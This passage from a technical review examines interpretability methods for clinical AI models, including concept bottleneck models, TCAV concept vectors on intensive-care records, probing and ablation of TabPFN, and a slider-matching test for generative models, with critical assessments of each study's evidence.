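The synthetic test used six clusters of 200 points, arranged in a hexagon. A straight line can divide the clusters into two groups in 15 ways, and each way is a possible concept. Classifying the points takes at least three concepts, and Brown and colleagues count seven combinations that work. With 20 proposals, their method found six of the seven. When they replaced step 3 with K-means clustering, which groups similar models and takes one from each group, the method found only one of the seven. The K-means version found slightly more of the individual concepts, 11 of the 15 compared with 9 for the original method.

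The health-record test used five vital signs at 2,252 time points from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Each of the five concepts is whether one vital sign is past a clinically undesirable threshold. The outcome is positive if at least two of the five thresholds are breached, so it was constructed from the measurements rather than taken from the patients' records.

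Without any concept labels, the 20 single-concept proposals included four of the five concepts. Every version of the method missed the fifth, blood pressure. A program counted a learned concept as a match if its F1 score was at least 0.9. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a concept catches with the share of its positive calls that are right. For example, if heart rate is too high at 200 time points, a learned concept that marks 200 time points and gets 180 of them right just passes.

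The test shows that the recognisable concepts were among the 20 proposals, but because no expert took part, it does not show that a clinician would have picked them out. The test was also fairly easy, because each concept was a threshold on one named column. Anxiety, which is spread over several drugs and diagnosis codes, would be harder to find and read.

Two further results are less encouraging than they first appear. Brown and colleagues report that the correct full set turned up within the first three proposals, which is surprising because no search for single concepts found blood pressure. The matching rule may explain this, since it requires every concept in a proposed set to match a true one but doesn't require the set to contain all five. When they fixed the concept for respiratory rate and asked for others to go with it, the method found only one or two of the remaining four. An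 expert who recognised only part of a set would need this follow-up step more than any other.

### An intensivist compares two sets

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), from the same research group, did show competing sets of concepts to a clinician in *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model predicts which intensive-care patients will need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The data covered 28 vital signs and laboratory values, recorded over six hours, for 15,552 patients from MIMIC-III. About 10% of the patients received vasopressors.

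The model first turns each series of measurements into 12 kinds of summary, including the mean, the slope and the proportion of time above a threshold that the model learns. This step comes from *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021). Each summary is readable, but 28 variables produce 336 of them, so Wu and colleagues group them into a few concepts, and found that four were enough. Training penalises concepts that use many features and pairs of concepts that use the same ones. A second program then rebuilds the concepts from scratch, repeatedly adding the feature that most improves the prediction, until the concepts have an average of ten features each.

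Models with similar accuracy came out with different concepts, as the argument above would predict. Wu and colleagues discussed two of the resulting lists with one intensivist. The first made sense:

- Urine output, mean arterial pressure and blood urea nitrogen suggested kidney function.
- Lactate and blood oxygen suggested sepsis.
- Consciousness, heart rate and breathing rate suggested how ill the patient was overall.
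- Carbon dioxide in the blood stood alone, as a sign of respiratory trouble.

Two of the four concepts in the second list were very similar. The other two did not readily bring any condition to mind. One grouped a measure of blood clotting with breathing rate, and the intensivist saw no obvious reason to combine them.

This is the only one of these studies in which a clinician saw rival sets from equally good models. It supports the basic idea, since one list was clearly easier to recognise. But the evidence is a conversation with one clinician, who interpreted the lists after the fact, and a knowledgeable reader can find an explanation for many groupings. For example, low arterial pressure fits an explanation based on the kidneys, but it would also predict the use of a drug that raises blood pressure whatever state the kidneys were in. Wu and colleagues leave open whether clinicians should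 label the concepts in advance or correct them during use.

### Concepts built from known columns

One way to avoid unreadable groupings is to keep each concept close to a column that already has a name. *Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming* (Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan, 2024) does this for tables. Its system, ProbChecklist, learns a checklist of *M* yes/no items and predicts a positive outcome if at least *T* of them are true. During training, each item has a probability instead of a yes or no, so the system can compute the probability that at least *T* are true and adjust the items gradually. After training, it rounds each item's probability to a yes or no.

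For tables, each checklist item is a learned threshold on one column. A checklist for sepsis included "last direct bilirubin ≥ 7.352", which needs no explanation. It also included "standard deviation of troponin I ≥ 0". A standard deviation can't be negative, so that item is true of every patient with a value unless the program had rescaled the column. A familiar column name doesn't guarantee a sensible concept. The method also didn't predict better than earlier checklists on this table. Its accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 63.7% for an older method by Makhija and colleagues.

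ProbChecklist can also learn items from images, time series and text. A neural network computes each of these items, which have no column names. For such data, Makhija and colleagues write that finding the pattern is "primarily based on visual inspection and expert knowledge". They demonstrate it on handwritten digits, using heat maps of the pixels that influence each item. One item seems to respond to a horizontal line or slight curve in the upper half of the digit. Anyone can check that at a glance, but checking the same kind of heat map over 24 hours of laboratory values would require a clinician and much more time. Makhija and colleagues also warn that models trained this way often reach high accuracy with concepts that have unintended meanings.

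In *TabCBM*, Zarlenga et al. (2023) allow a concept in a table to be more than a single threshold, and offer what they call the first definition of a high-level concept for tabular data. Their networks can learn with some concept labels or none, and an expert can correct a mispredicted concept to improve the prediction. Like Brown and colleagues, they measure interpretability by whether the model rediscovers concepts that the researchers already know. This is a good test of the model's ability to find concepts, but it cannot show how a user would interpret a concept nobody had defined.

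### Concepts that arrive with a name

A language model can start from the other end and propose the concept in words. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, use one in a system called BC-LLM, which writes each concept as a yes/no question about a patient's notes. It works as follows:

1. The language model extracts key phrases from every note, such as "diabetes".
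2. The program drops one of its current questions and splits the patients at random into two parts. In the first part, it finds the phrases that best predict the outcome once the remaining questions have had their say.
3. The language model sees those phrases and suggests replacements, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" It then answers each question for every patient.
4. The second part of the patients decides whether a replacement stays.

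In the basic version of step 4, the new question replaces the old one with probability min(1, *R*), where

*R* = P(outcomes in the second part, given the new question) / P(outcomes in the second part, given the old one).

The method always accepts a question that makes the outcomes twice as probable, and it accepts a question that makes them half as probable half the time. The language model can suggest nonsensical questions, but testing them against the data tends to remove them.

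BC-LLM repeats this for each question in turn and keeps every set it passes through, so it also ends up with several sets that fit. The alternatives are much easier to read than those in Wu and colleagues' second list. In one experiment, the alternatives included many variations on whether the patient smokes. These could not be distinguished using the data, but a clinician could choose among them in seconds.

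Feng and colleagues tested whether BC-LLM recovers known concepts by simulating an outcome from five concepts in real hospital notes: alcohol, smoking, recreational drugs, unemployment and retirement. The language model had no prior knowledge of what the outcome meant. With 400 patients, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the five true concepts, and it recovered more of them than the rival methods did.

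They also tried BC-LLM on a hospital's model for predicting whether heart failure patients would be readmitted. Adding four concepts from the notes raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random readmitted patient above a random patient who wasn't readmitted, so 0.5 is guessing. The 95% interval for the new figure ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is uncertain. Four clinicians then rated the concepts for clinical relevance from 1 to 3, without knowing which method each came from. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's averaged above 2.1. The clinicians liked that the concepts covered things the table rarely records, such as substance dependence, and that the hospital could act on some of them, for example by scheduling follow-up appointments.

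The clinicians rated the questions, so their ratings don't show that the language model answered correctly or that a concept predicts readmission for the reason its name suggests.

### When the name and the measurement differ

Feng and colleagues use a bird example to show how a concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't describe. A person asked whether a blue-breasted bird has a grey breast answers 0. A model that gives graded answers may output 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is grey. That 0.2 helps the later stage identify the species, but it has nothing to do with a grey breast. BC-LLM mostly uses yes-or-no answers and never trains them together with the prediction.

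Firm answers to clear questions can also mislead. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor called HACHI, in which a clinical team reviews the model after each round and changes the instructions. On one project, the team was a paediatric emergency clinician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists, all of whom also co-wrote the paper. They wanted five concepts that predict whether a child with a head injury has a traumatic brain injury. They started with 400 children who had a traumatic brain injury and 400 who did not, from two hospital campuses.

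| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What they changed for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One concept followed how staff write notes; another gave away the diagnosis | Questions had to be about the patient; children with earlier scan results came out |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | A concept's effect had to go in the direction the language model expected |
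| 3 | 0.90 | AUC was 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other | Both campuses got equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | AUC was 0.93 and 0.80 | – |

The first-round model scored best but was the least trustworthy. One of its concepts was whether the note mentions the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. That is an accurate description of the note but gives little direct information about the child. Another concept was "brain bleed". A clinician rating the concepts for relevance would probably have given it full marks, but doctors usually learn of a bleed from the scan that the model is supposed to help them decide on. Many of the children had also arrived from another emergency department already diagnosed.

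The change after round 2 is harder to judge. It excludes concepts whose effect looks wrong, but it doesn't explain why a normal coma score had seemed to raise the risk. The language model also supplied the expected effects, so the check is limited by the model's medical knowledge.

The final concepts were loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma and a normal gait. On the same notes, PECARN, the rule that emergency departments use most for these children, had an AUC of 0.75, though its designers aimed above all to miss no injuries. A model built from a list of risk factors drawn up only once reached 0.88. Most of the gain over PECARN therefore did not require repeated reviews, which helped most clearly by catching concepts that did not mean what they seemed to.

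Language models can also extend a list of concepts that clinicians already use. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. A language model labels additional concepts from the notes so that the bottleneck model relies less on misleading signals in the original concepts. Here too, someone has to check that the new labels match the concepts' names.

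In one such check, Feng and colleagues found that HACHI's "head trauma" concept partly measured whether anyone could say what had happened to the child. The team had selected the children by diagnosis codes for head trauma or brain injury, so asking about head trauma should hardly have distinguished between them. But the language model's answers showed that in about 5% of cases, staff suspected an injury that nobody had witnessed and had no reliable history to go on, as with an abandoned child.

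## Testing a model for a concept the user has named

A concept bottleneck requires training a new model. Often a hospital already has a model, and a doctor wants to know whether its predictions depend on a particular concept, such as infection. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed a test for this, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user supplies examples of the concept, and the test leaves the model unchanged.

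### How TCAV works

Suppose a network recognises zebras and the user wonders whether stripes matter to it.

1. The user collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs.
2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the internal values *a* at one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets of values apart. This is a linear probe, and the direction *v* perpendicular to its dividing plane is the concept activation vector.
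4. For each photograph of a zebra, the program computes how fast the zebra score *h* would change if *a* moved slightly along *v*. This is *S* = ∇*h*(*a*)·*v*, where ∇*h*(*a*) lists how strongly the score responds to each internal value.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive.

Suppose there are two internal values and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with ∇*h* = (2, −1) has *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and counts towards the score, while one with ∇*h* = (1, −1) has *S* = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and does not. If *S* is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of *S*, so a concept that raises every prediction very slightly scores 1, the same as a concept that raises every prediction a lot.

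TCAV adds step 4 to an ordinary probe, using *S* to test whether the zebra score changes when the internal values move in the direction the probe found.

Any two sets of photographs will produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test removed it.

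To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were more reliable in some training sets than in others. Removing the captions showed how much each network had relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched the result. Fifty online workers tried to judge this reliance from heat maps of important pixels and were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The workers never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well people understand them.

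The medical test used a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. TCAV indicated that one kind of aneurysm mattered for the "mild" grade, although that kind is typical of a worse grade. Consistent with this, the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight.

### Why patients are harder to collect than photographs

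For one of the tests by Kim and colleagues, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough. No such search engine exists for patients, and reviewing the 161 hospital stays used for one of the concepts described below would take about 80 hours at 30 minutes a chart.

Checking what a direction represents is also harder with patient records than with images. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. A viewer can see at once that the direction has something to do with suits. The same check on patients would return the table rows most similar to a direction for "infected", and it would be hard to see at a glance what those rows have in common.

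Patients also change over time, unlike a photograph of a zebra. An infection starts on one day and ends on another, so the user has to choose a time as well as a patient.

### Rules in place of hand-picked patients

Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, solved the first of these problems by writing rules that select the examples. They used records of 47,296 adults from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, with 70,770 features for every hour and no written notes. Their model was a recurrent network, which processes the hours in order and passes information from each hour to the next. Every hour, it predicted whether the patient would have an acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours, with an AUC of 0.80.

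With clinical input, they defined four concepts:

| Concept | Patients with the concept | Patients for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Normal kidney function, later a stage 2 injury (of 3) | No injury, at least one normal creatinine test |
| NSAIDs | Normal kidney function, then an NSAID, then an injury | Normal kidney function, then an injury without an NSAID |
| Antibiotics | As for NSAIDs, but with an antibiotic | As for NSAIDs, but without an antibiotic |
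| Sex | Women who had an injury | Men who had an injury |

NSAIDs are painkillers, such as naproxen, that can harm the kidneys. The patients in both NSAID groups have a kidney injury, because a comparison with healthy patients would mostly have found the direction for kidney injury. Mincu and colleagues also chose comparison patients who resembled the others in age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to injury, and whether they died in hospital.

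A rule is very easy to run, but it can select patients only by what their records contain. The NSAID rule finds patients whose injury followed the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The antibiotics rule is a proxy for sepsis, but its drug list includes vancomycin and gentamicin, which can themselves damage the kidneys, and cefazolin, which many patients get before surgery to prevent infection. The direction found with this rule could therefore reflect infection, drug damage, recent surgery or a mixture of these.

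### Choosing the hours

Mincu and colleagues compared three ways to turn a stretch of a patient's record into training examples for the classifier:

- the internal values at the final hour, such as the hour of the kidney injury
- the internal values at several hours spread over a window, such as the last 24 hours
- the change in the internal values between the first hour and the last

For the kidney injury concept, all three directions were about 90% accurate in the first layer on held-out examples of the same kind. Differences appeared when Mincu and colleagues applied the directions to every hour of new patients' stays. Among patients with the concept, the final-hour direction was right for only about 30% of hours and the change direction for about 40%. The researchers concluded that these two had probably overfitted to particular hours, and chose the 24-hour window.

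That conclusion is questionable because the rules don't specify when a concept is present. The comparison therefore counted every hour of these patients' stays as positive, even when their kidneys were still normal, and a direction that responded only to the injury would have done badly. Choosing the direction that works at all hours may favour one that marks a type of patient over one that marks an event.

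Once they had a direction *v*, they computed two quantities for every hour. The first is *S*, as in TCAV, which measures the concept's effect on the predicted risk. The second measures whether the concept is appearing in the patient, by computing how closely the change in the internal values over the past 24 hours points along *v*. They needed both because a concept can be present without affecting the prediction.

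### A check with a known answer, and the results on patients

Mincu and colleagues first tried the method on 10,000 artificial time series, each with ten columns of random noise over 100 time steps. Each of two invented concepts could switch on at a random moment. When a concept switched on, it added a wave to five of the columns and changed its own label from 0 to 1. A network learned to predict both labels with 95% accuracy. The prediction for each label responded to that label's concept and hardly at all to the other, as it should. The measure of a concept's presence was negative before the concept switched on and rose sharply afterwards.

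This test was easy because the two concepts occurred independently and affected different columns. But in a hospital, infection, antibiotics and kidney injury tend to occur in the same patients.

For the real records, Mincu and colleagues tested whether the classifier did better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels. They drew 100 resamples of the examples and shuffled the labels ten times in each, which gave 1,000 shuffled results. They accepted a direction only if both its accuracy and its AUC beat those results at *p* < 0.05.

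| Concept | Accuracy in layers 1, 2 and 3 | Better than shuffled labels? | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 89%, 82%, 76% | Yes | Raises it |
| NSAIDs | 80%, 66%, 60% | Yes | Small and unclear |
| Antibiotics | 61%, 65%, 63% | Yes | Raises it |
| Sex | 49%, 50%, 51% | No | – |

The kidney injury result is a sanity check, since the concept is nearly the same as the outcome. The researchers found no usable direction for sex, which was not among the network's inputs. They warn that this doesn't prove the network ignores sex, because the groups may have been too varied or the window badly chosen.

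The antibiotics result would interest a clinician most, but its concept vector is weak. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifiers behind concept vectors are typically 80% to 95% accurate. The antibiotics classifier is 61% to 65% accurate, so it misclassifies more than a third of the examples. The significance test shows only that such a result is unlikely with shuffled labels.

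The NSAID direction also seems to follow something other than NSAIDs, perhaps partly the approach of a kidney injury. Presence rose as the injury approached, but it reached similar levels in the comparison patients, who had not taken the drug. In one patient who received antibiotics, the match with the antibiotics direction appeared near the time of the injury, not when the drug was given. Mincu and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions capture wider clinical states rather than single drugs. If so, "antibiotics" is a doubtful name for the state that direction captures.

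Mincu and colleagues also ranked single features by two attribution methods. The two lists of 15 shared little beyond creatinine and urea, the standard blood measures of kidney function, and "Bair hugger", a warming blanket, came first in one of them. A doctor would find "infection raises the risk" much easier to use than either list, if it is true. One clinician assessed the concepts and results. They left to future work the question of whether such explanations help clinicians to act or patients to recover.

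### When the direction follows a correlated concept

The main objection to TCAV is that the direction may track something that is only correlated with the concept. Suppose a layer has two internal values, one for anxiety and one for insomnia, and the network predicts a prescription from insomnia alone. Anxious patients often sleep badly, so a classifier trained on patients with and without anxiety may use both values and arrive at *v* = (0.8, 0.6). The prediction responds only to the second value, say with ∇*h* = (0, 2). Then *S* = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for every patient, and anxiety gets the maximum TCAV score of 1, even though changing the anxiety value alone would not change the prediction.

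Retraining the classifier 500 times or shuffling the labels does not help, because these checks guard against directions that arise by chance, and the correlation here is real and appears every time.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured how large the problem can be. They trained a skin cancer classifier on photographs with no microscope lens in view, so it could not have learned to use the lens as a clue. They then audited it with photographs in which they had added a lens to some of the melanomas. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance, and the scores from two kinds of concept vector stayed high throughout. All of these scores should have been zero, because the correlation came from the auditor's choice of photographs, not from the model.

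Their own method, ICON, analyzes all the concepts together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome, and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. ICON gave the unused lens less than 1%. When they trained networks that did rely on the lens, its share rose to as much as 43%, so ICON does not give every concept a low score. It also reports how much variation none of the listed concepts explains, which can indicate that an important concept is missing.

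ICON can only adjust for concepts that somebody has listed and labelled. It also attributes shared variation to the strongest contributor, so it may understate the network's use of a concept that overlaps with a stronger one. Rane and colleagues tested the method on simulated images, skin photographs and brain scans, not on health records. But rules like those of Mincu and colleagues could label many concepts in a record with little effort, so combining them with ICON seems worth trying.

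Other precautions are simpler. Kim and colleagues suggest training the classifier on two related concepts, such as stripes against dots, instead of one concept against random examples. The NSAID comparison uses the same idea, which removes what the two groups share but not their other differences. Nicolson and colleagues recommend repeating the test in several layers and checking whether the directions for related concepts overlap more than expected. In a skin cancer example, they also found that the choice of negative examples can substantially change what a direction means. A user who reports a TCAV result for "infection" should therefore say what she compared infection with.

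The most direct control would be to change only the concept. Causal Concept Effect does this by using a generative model to produce versions of an instance with and without the concept, then comparing the predictions. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) recommends it as a supplement to other concept-based explanations. With images, a person can look at the two versions and see whether anything besides the concept has changed. Mincu and colleagues, whose health records had 70,770 features per hour, expected that even training and evaluating the generator would be difficult.

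### Tables whose columns have no fixed meaning

In the kidney network, each input always represented the same variable, such as creatinine. The inputs to TabPFN, a general model for tables, have no fixed meaning, so the third column might be age in one table and price in the next. TabPFN's developers trained it on a large collection of synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled rows and a new row, it predicts the missing label in a single pass, without changing its weights. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, report that version 2.5 accepts up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, so the psychiatric dataset that Lage and Doshi-Velez used would fit.

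TabPFN cannot have a lasting internal representation of creatinine, because nothing in its input identifies which column holds creatinine. To find out what it computes, researchers instead generated tables from formulas, so they knew which quantities a calculation might involve.

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, tested version 2 with two formulas. The first was *z* = *αx* + *βy*. They generated many tables with different coefficients *α* and *β*, ran the model on each, and trained one probe to read the coefficients from the internal values. The probe failed even on its own training data. They then merged the tables into one and added a column that showed which pair of coefficients applied to each row. With this change the probe succeeded, improving sharply at layer 6.

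The contrast suggests that the model has no universal code for a coefficient. It also raises the objection about correlates again, because in the merged table the probe could succeed by identifying which group a row came from, even if no value in the model represents *α* itself. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar consider this the likely explanation.

The second formula was *z* = *a*·*b* + *c*, which requires a multiplication and then an addition. A probe could read the product *a*·*b* well from about layer 6, and less well towards the end. The answer *z* was readable by layer 5. But applying the model's own output step to the internal values of earlier layers gave the right answer only from about layer 7 or 8. The model apparently has the answer before converting it into the form that the output step needs.

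The probes do not establish Gupta, Sethi and Kumar's conclusion that the model follows the order of operations, computing the product first and then the sum. A linear probe that can decode both the answer *z* and *c* can also decode *z* − *c*, which equals *a*·*b*, even if the model never used the product as a step. The answer also became decodable no later than the product did.

### Changing parts of the model

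Interventions are stronger evidence, because they show what the prediction depends on. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (a different Gupta), used two:

- In patching, they ran the model on a corrupted table, copied in one component's values from a run on the clean table, and measured how much of the clean prediction came back.
- In ablation, they removed a component and measured how far the prediction moved.

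They studied version 2.5, which has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. Each layer has three attention heads that pass information between columns. One set of tables followed *a*·*b* + *c*, and in the other the answer was the square of the sum of 50 columns. The largest effect of removing each head, in standard deviations, was:

| | *a*·*b* + *c* | Squared sum of 50 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
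| Head 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| Head 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

Head 2 had the largest effect in both cases, but in layers at opposite ends of the model. The effect was small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In the patching test on the first formula, restoring the best layer of each head had a similar effect (0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations), so head 2 did not stand out.

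They also removed whole blocks of columns. Removing the blocks they labelled *a* and *b* changed the prediction by 37% and 39%, but removing the one labelled *c* changed it by 1%, which is odd because the formula depends on *c*. The labels may be wrong. According to the paper's appendix, the software expands the three columns to seven and packs them three to a block, so the blocks cannot correspond one to one to *a*, *b* and *c*. If the order is as described, the third block holds only an extra column that the software adds.

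In the last experiment, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues tried to steer the model. They averaged the difference in internal values between inputs with the multiplication and inputs with *b* set to 0, then added this direction to the model's values for new rows. The predictions did not improve. The differences were large for individual rows, but averaging shrank them about 300-fold. They attribute this to TabPFN working out each task afresh from the rows it is given, which leaves no stable direction to add. The experiment covered one formula and one way of computing the direction.

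Balef and colleagues skipped, repeated or swapped layers in six models, including three versions of TabPFN, on 49 classification tasks that used real tables. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the following layers often compensated. A component can therefore contribute to the normal calculation even if removing it has little effect, because other parts may take over. They also trained a small model that applied a single layer six times, and it performed about as well as one with six different layers. Much of the depth seems to be used to refine the same answer repeatedly.

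There is fair evidence that TabPFN builds up its answer in stages and that the early layers are hard to replace. A doctor still can't learn from this why the model gave her patient a high risk. A researcher who looks for *a*·*b* knows the formula that produced the table, but nobody has a formula for who will need an antipsychotic. The finding that head 2 matters at layer 16 also has no clinical meaning until someone finds out what information the head passes on.

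A hospital could still try TCAV on TabPFN with its own table, since probes worked within a single table. It could use a rule to select patients with and without anxiety, then fit a direction for that concept. The probes failed across tables, which suggests that another hospital could not reuse the direction, and even the same hospital might have to fit it again after adding patients. None of the three studies tested a concept that a clinician would name.

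## Moving sliders to find out what a learned dimension means

TCAV starts from a concept the user has in mind. A user without one can instead change one learned dimension at a time and watch how the data changes. This requires a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers *z* (the learned dimensions) into a complete instance *x* = *g*(*z*), such as an image. Each dimension gets a slider, and moving the slider changes the instance.

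Sliders are easiest to understand if the dimensions are disentangled, meaning that each corresponds to a single factor behind the data. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) gives the example of a face generator in which an entangled dimension might change the hairstyle and skin tone together. A disentangled model would have a separate dimension for each.

Several formulas score disentanglement, but they need the true factors, which are usually known only for artificial data. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, wanted a test that works on real data and involves people. In their task, interactive reconstruction, the user moves the sliders until the generated instance matches a target. They expected people who understood what the sliders meant to do this more quickly and reliably.

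### How the matching task works

The task has four parts that the researcher must choose: the generator *g*, a distance *d* between two instances, a threshold *ε* below which they count as a match, and a time limit *T*. Each question then runs as follows:

1. The program draws two settings of the sliders, *z* and *z*′, usually from instances that it held back from training.
2. It shows the user *x* = *g*(*z*) and the target *x*′ = *g*(*z*′), along with a percentage for how closely they agree.
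3. The user moves the sliders, and *x* changes as she does so.
4. The question ends when *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε*. If she has tried for *T* seconds without success, she may skip it.

The generator also made the target, so an exact solution always exists. The task therefore tests whether people understand the generator, and a generator that barely resembles the real data could still score well.

One of the datasets consists of curves, each a straight line plus a wave, measured at 64 points in time:

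*x*ₜ = *z*₁*t* + *z*₂ + *z*₃ sin(*z*₄*t* + *z*₅).

With this formula as the generator, the five sliders control the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. The distance between the two curves is the share of the 64 points at which they differ by more than 0.5. The threshold is 0.1, so at most six points may differ by more than 0.5. The time limit is 30 seconds.

The second dataset, dSprites, has black-and-white images of squares, ellipses and hearts in different sizes, positions and rotations. The third, MNIST, has handwritten digits. For the digits, the distance between two images is the number of pixels that are white in only one of them divided by the number that are white in at least one. The threshold is 0.25 and the time limit is 45 seconds. Ross and colleagues chose these thresholds in small trials, looking for the point at which people felt the two instances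 were close enough.

### Results on shapes and curves

For the shapes and curves, Ross and colleagues knew the true factors, so they could build a known-good model with one slider for each. They compared it with two models that learned their own five dimensions. A plain autoencoder has an encoder that compresses each instance into five numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the instance from them. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the numbers need not have separate meanings. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that outputs a distribution *q*(*z*|*x*) instead of fixed numbers, and training minimises

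rebuilding error + KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *N*(0, *I*)).

The KL term measures how far that distribution is from a standard normal distribution. Many researchers believe this penalty makes the dimensions more interpretable.

Ninety online workers took part, but only 30 of them did the matching task, 15 for each dataset. The other 60 did a guessing task described below. Everyone worked with all three models. The average share of matching questions solved was:

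| | Shapes | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Known-good model | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| VAE | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The difference between the known-good model and the plain autoencoder was significant on both datasets, even after a strict correction for the paper's 435 statistical tests. The models' ranking also matched their ranking by the disentanglement formulas.

Ross and colleagues had earlier watched three graduate students try the tasks while thinking aloud. One student worked out what all five sliders of the known-good shape model did during the first question. Another student, using the autoencoder for curves, gave up on working out the sliders and moved them to raise the agreement percentage. People can evidently solve some questions without understanding the model, so a completion rate of 0.34 doesn't mean they understood a third of it. The score is more useful for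 comparing models on the same data.

### Why guessing from examples gave the wrong answer

The guessing task is closer to how researchers usually explain learned features. The participant saw one instance and had to say whether a particular dimension was low, medium or high. One version showed eight exemplars for each level. The other showed traversals, which are rows of generated instances in which one dimension rises in seven equal steps while the others stay fixed.

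Neither version clearly separated the models. With exemplars of shapes, people were right 75% of the time for the known-good model and 61% for the autoencoder. Guessing would give 33%. With exemplars of curves, they did better on the autoencoder, at 81% against 65% for the known-good model. Neither difference passed the strict significance threshold, but the second is in the wrong direction, and the think-aloud sessions suggest why.

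The autoencoder's "high" curves looked much alike, and so did its "low" curves. Participants could match the new curve to the most similar group without knowing what the dimension meant. One student described the approach as "blind trust" in visual matching.

The known-good model, meanwhile, had ambiguities that came from its formula. A phase near 0 and a phase near 2π produce almost the same wave, so the "low" and "high" exemplars were nearly indistinguishable. If the amplitude *z*₃ is close to 0, the frequency has almost no visible effect. A large, slow wave can look like a sloping line. These ambiguities do less harm in the matching task because the program compares the curves, not the slider settings, so a user who ends up at the other end of the phase slider has still matched the target.

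The layout of the images also affected people's answers. In the traversals of shapes, people were almost always right about vertical position but struggled with horizontal position, probably because the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images. Their understanding of the two dimensions is very unlikely to have differed as much as their accuracy did.

### Handwritten digits

The digits have no known factors, so Ross and colleagues compared models that researchers believed to be more or less interpretable. They gave each of 105 online workers one model and seven matching questions. The models with five continuous or mixed dimensions had these completion rates:

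- plain autoencoder, 0.38
- VAE, 0.40
- InfoGAN, which learns by trying to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, 0.51
- β-TCVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between the dimensions, 0.62
- a β-TCVAE that also received the digit labels during training, 0.73

The last model let the user choose the digit with a button, and all ten participants in a further think-aloud study mentioned this, so part of the model's lead comes from a concept that the researchers supplied. Participants also agreed on names for some of its other dimensions, such as rotation and thickness. With the β-TCVAE, one participant understood physically what some sliders did but had no agreed words for their effects. The matching task gives full credit for such a dimension, even though the dimension matches no concept that a doctor could write in a note.

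The extra penalty in the β-TCVAE is (*β* − 1) KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *q*(*z*₁)*q*(*z*₂)…), with *β* = 10. It is zero if the dimensions are statistically independent. Independence is a reasonable aim for the artificial shapes, because a heart is no more likely than a square to be on the left. In health records, obesity and diabetes often occur together, so the penalty discourages the model from giving each condition its own dimension.

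Reducing overlap between dimensions can still improve a score calculated by formula. *Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026) reports that a penalty on correlated dimensions raised a disentanglement score from 0.28 to 0.61 in a model of kidney transplant patients' records. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) examines the link between disentanglement and interpretability in systems that recommend products, but measures interpretability with attribution methods instead of asking people. Scores like these can't show whether a user would recognise what a dimension means.

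### Who dropped out of the results

Ross and colleagues excluded a third of the workers who were tested on digits, keeping 105 of 156, and 22% of those tested on shapes and curves (25 of 115). On the digits, they kept only people who had solved at least one of the seven questions, partly because some workers never noticed that they could use the buttons.

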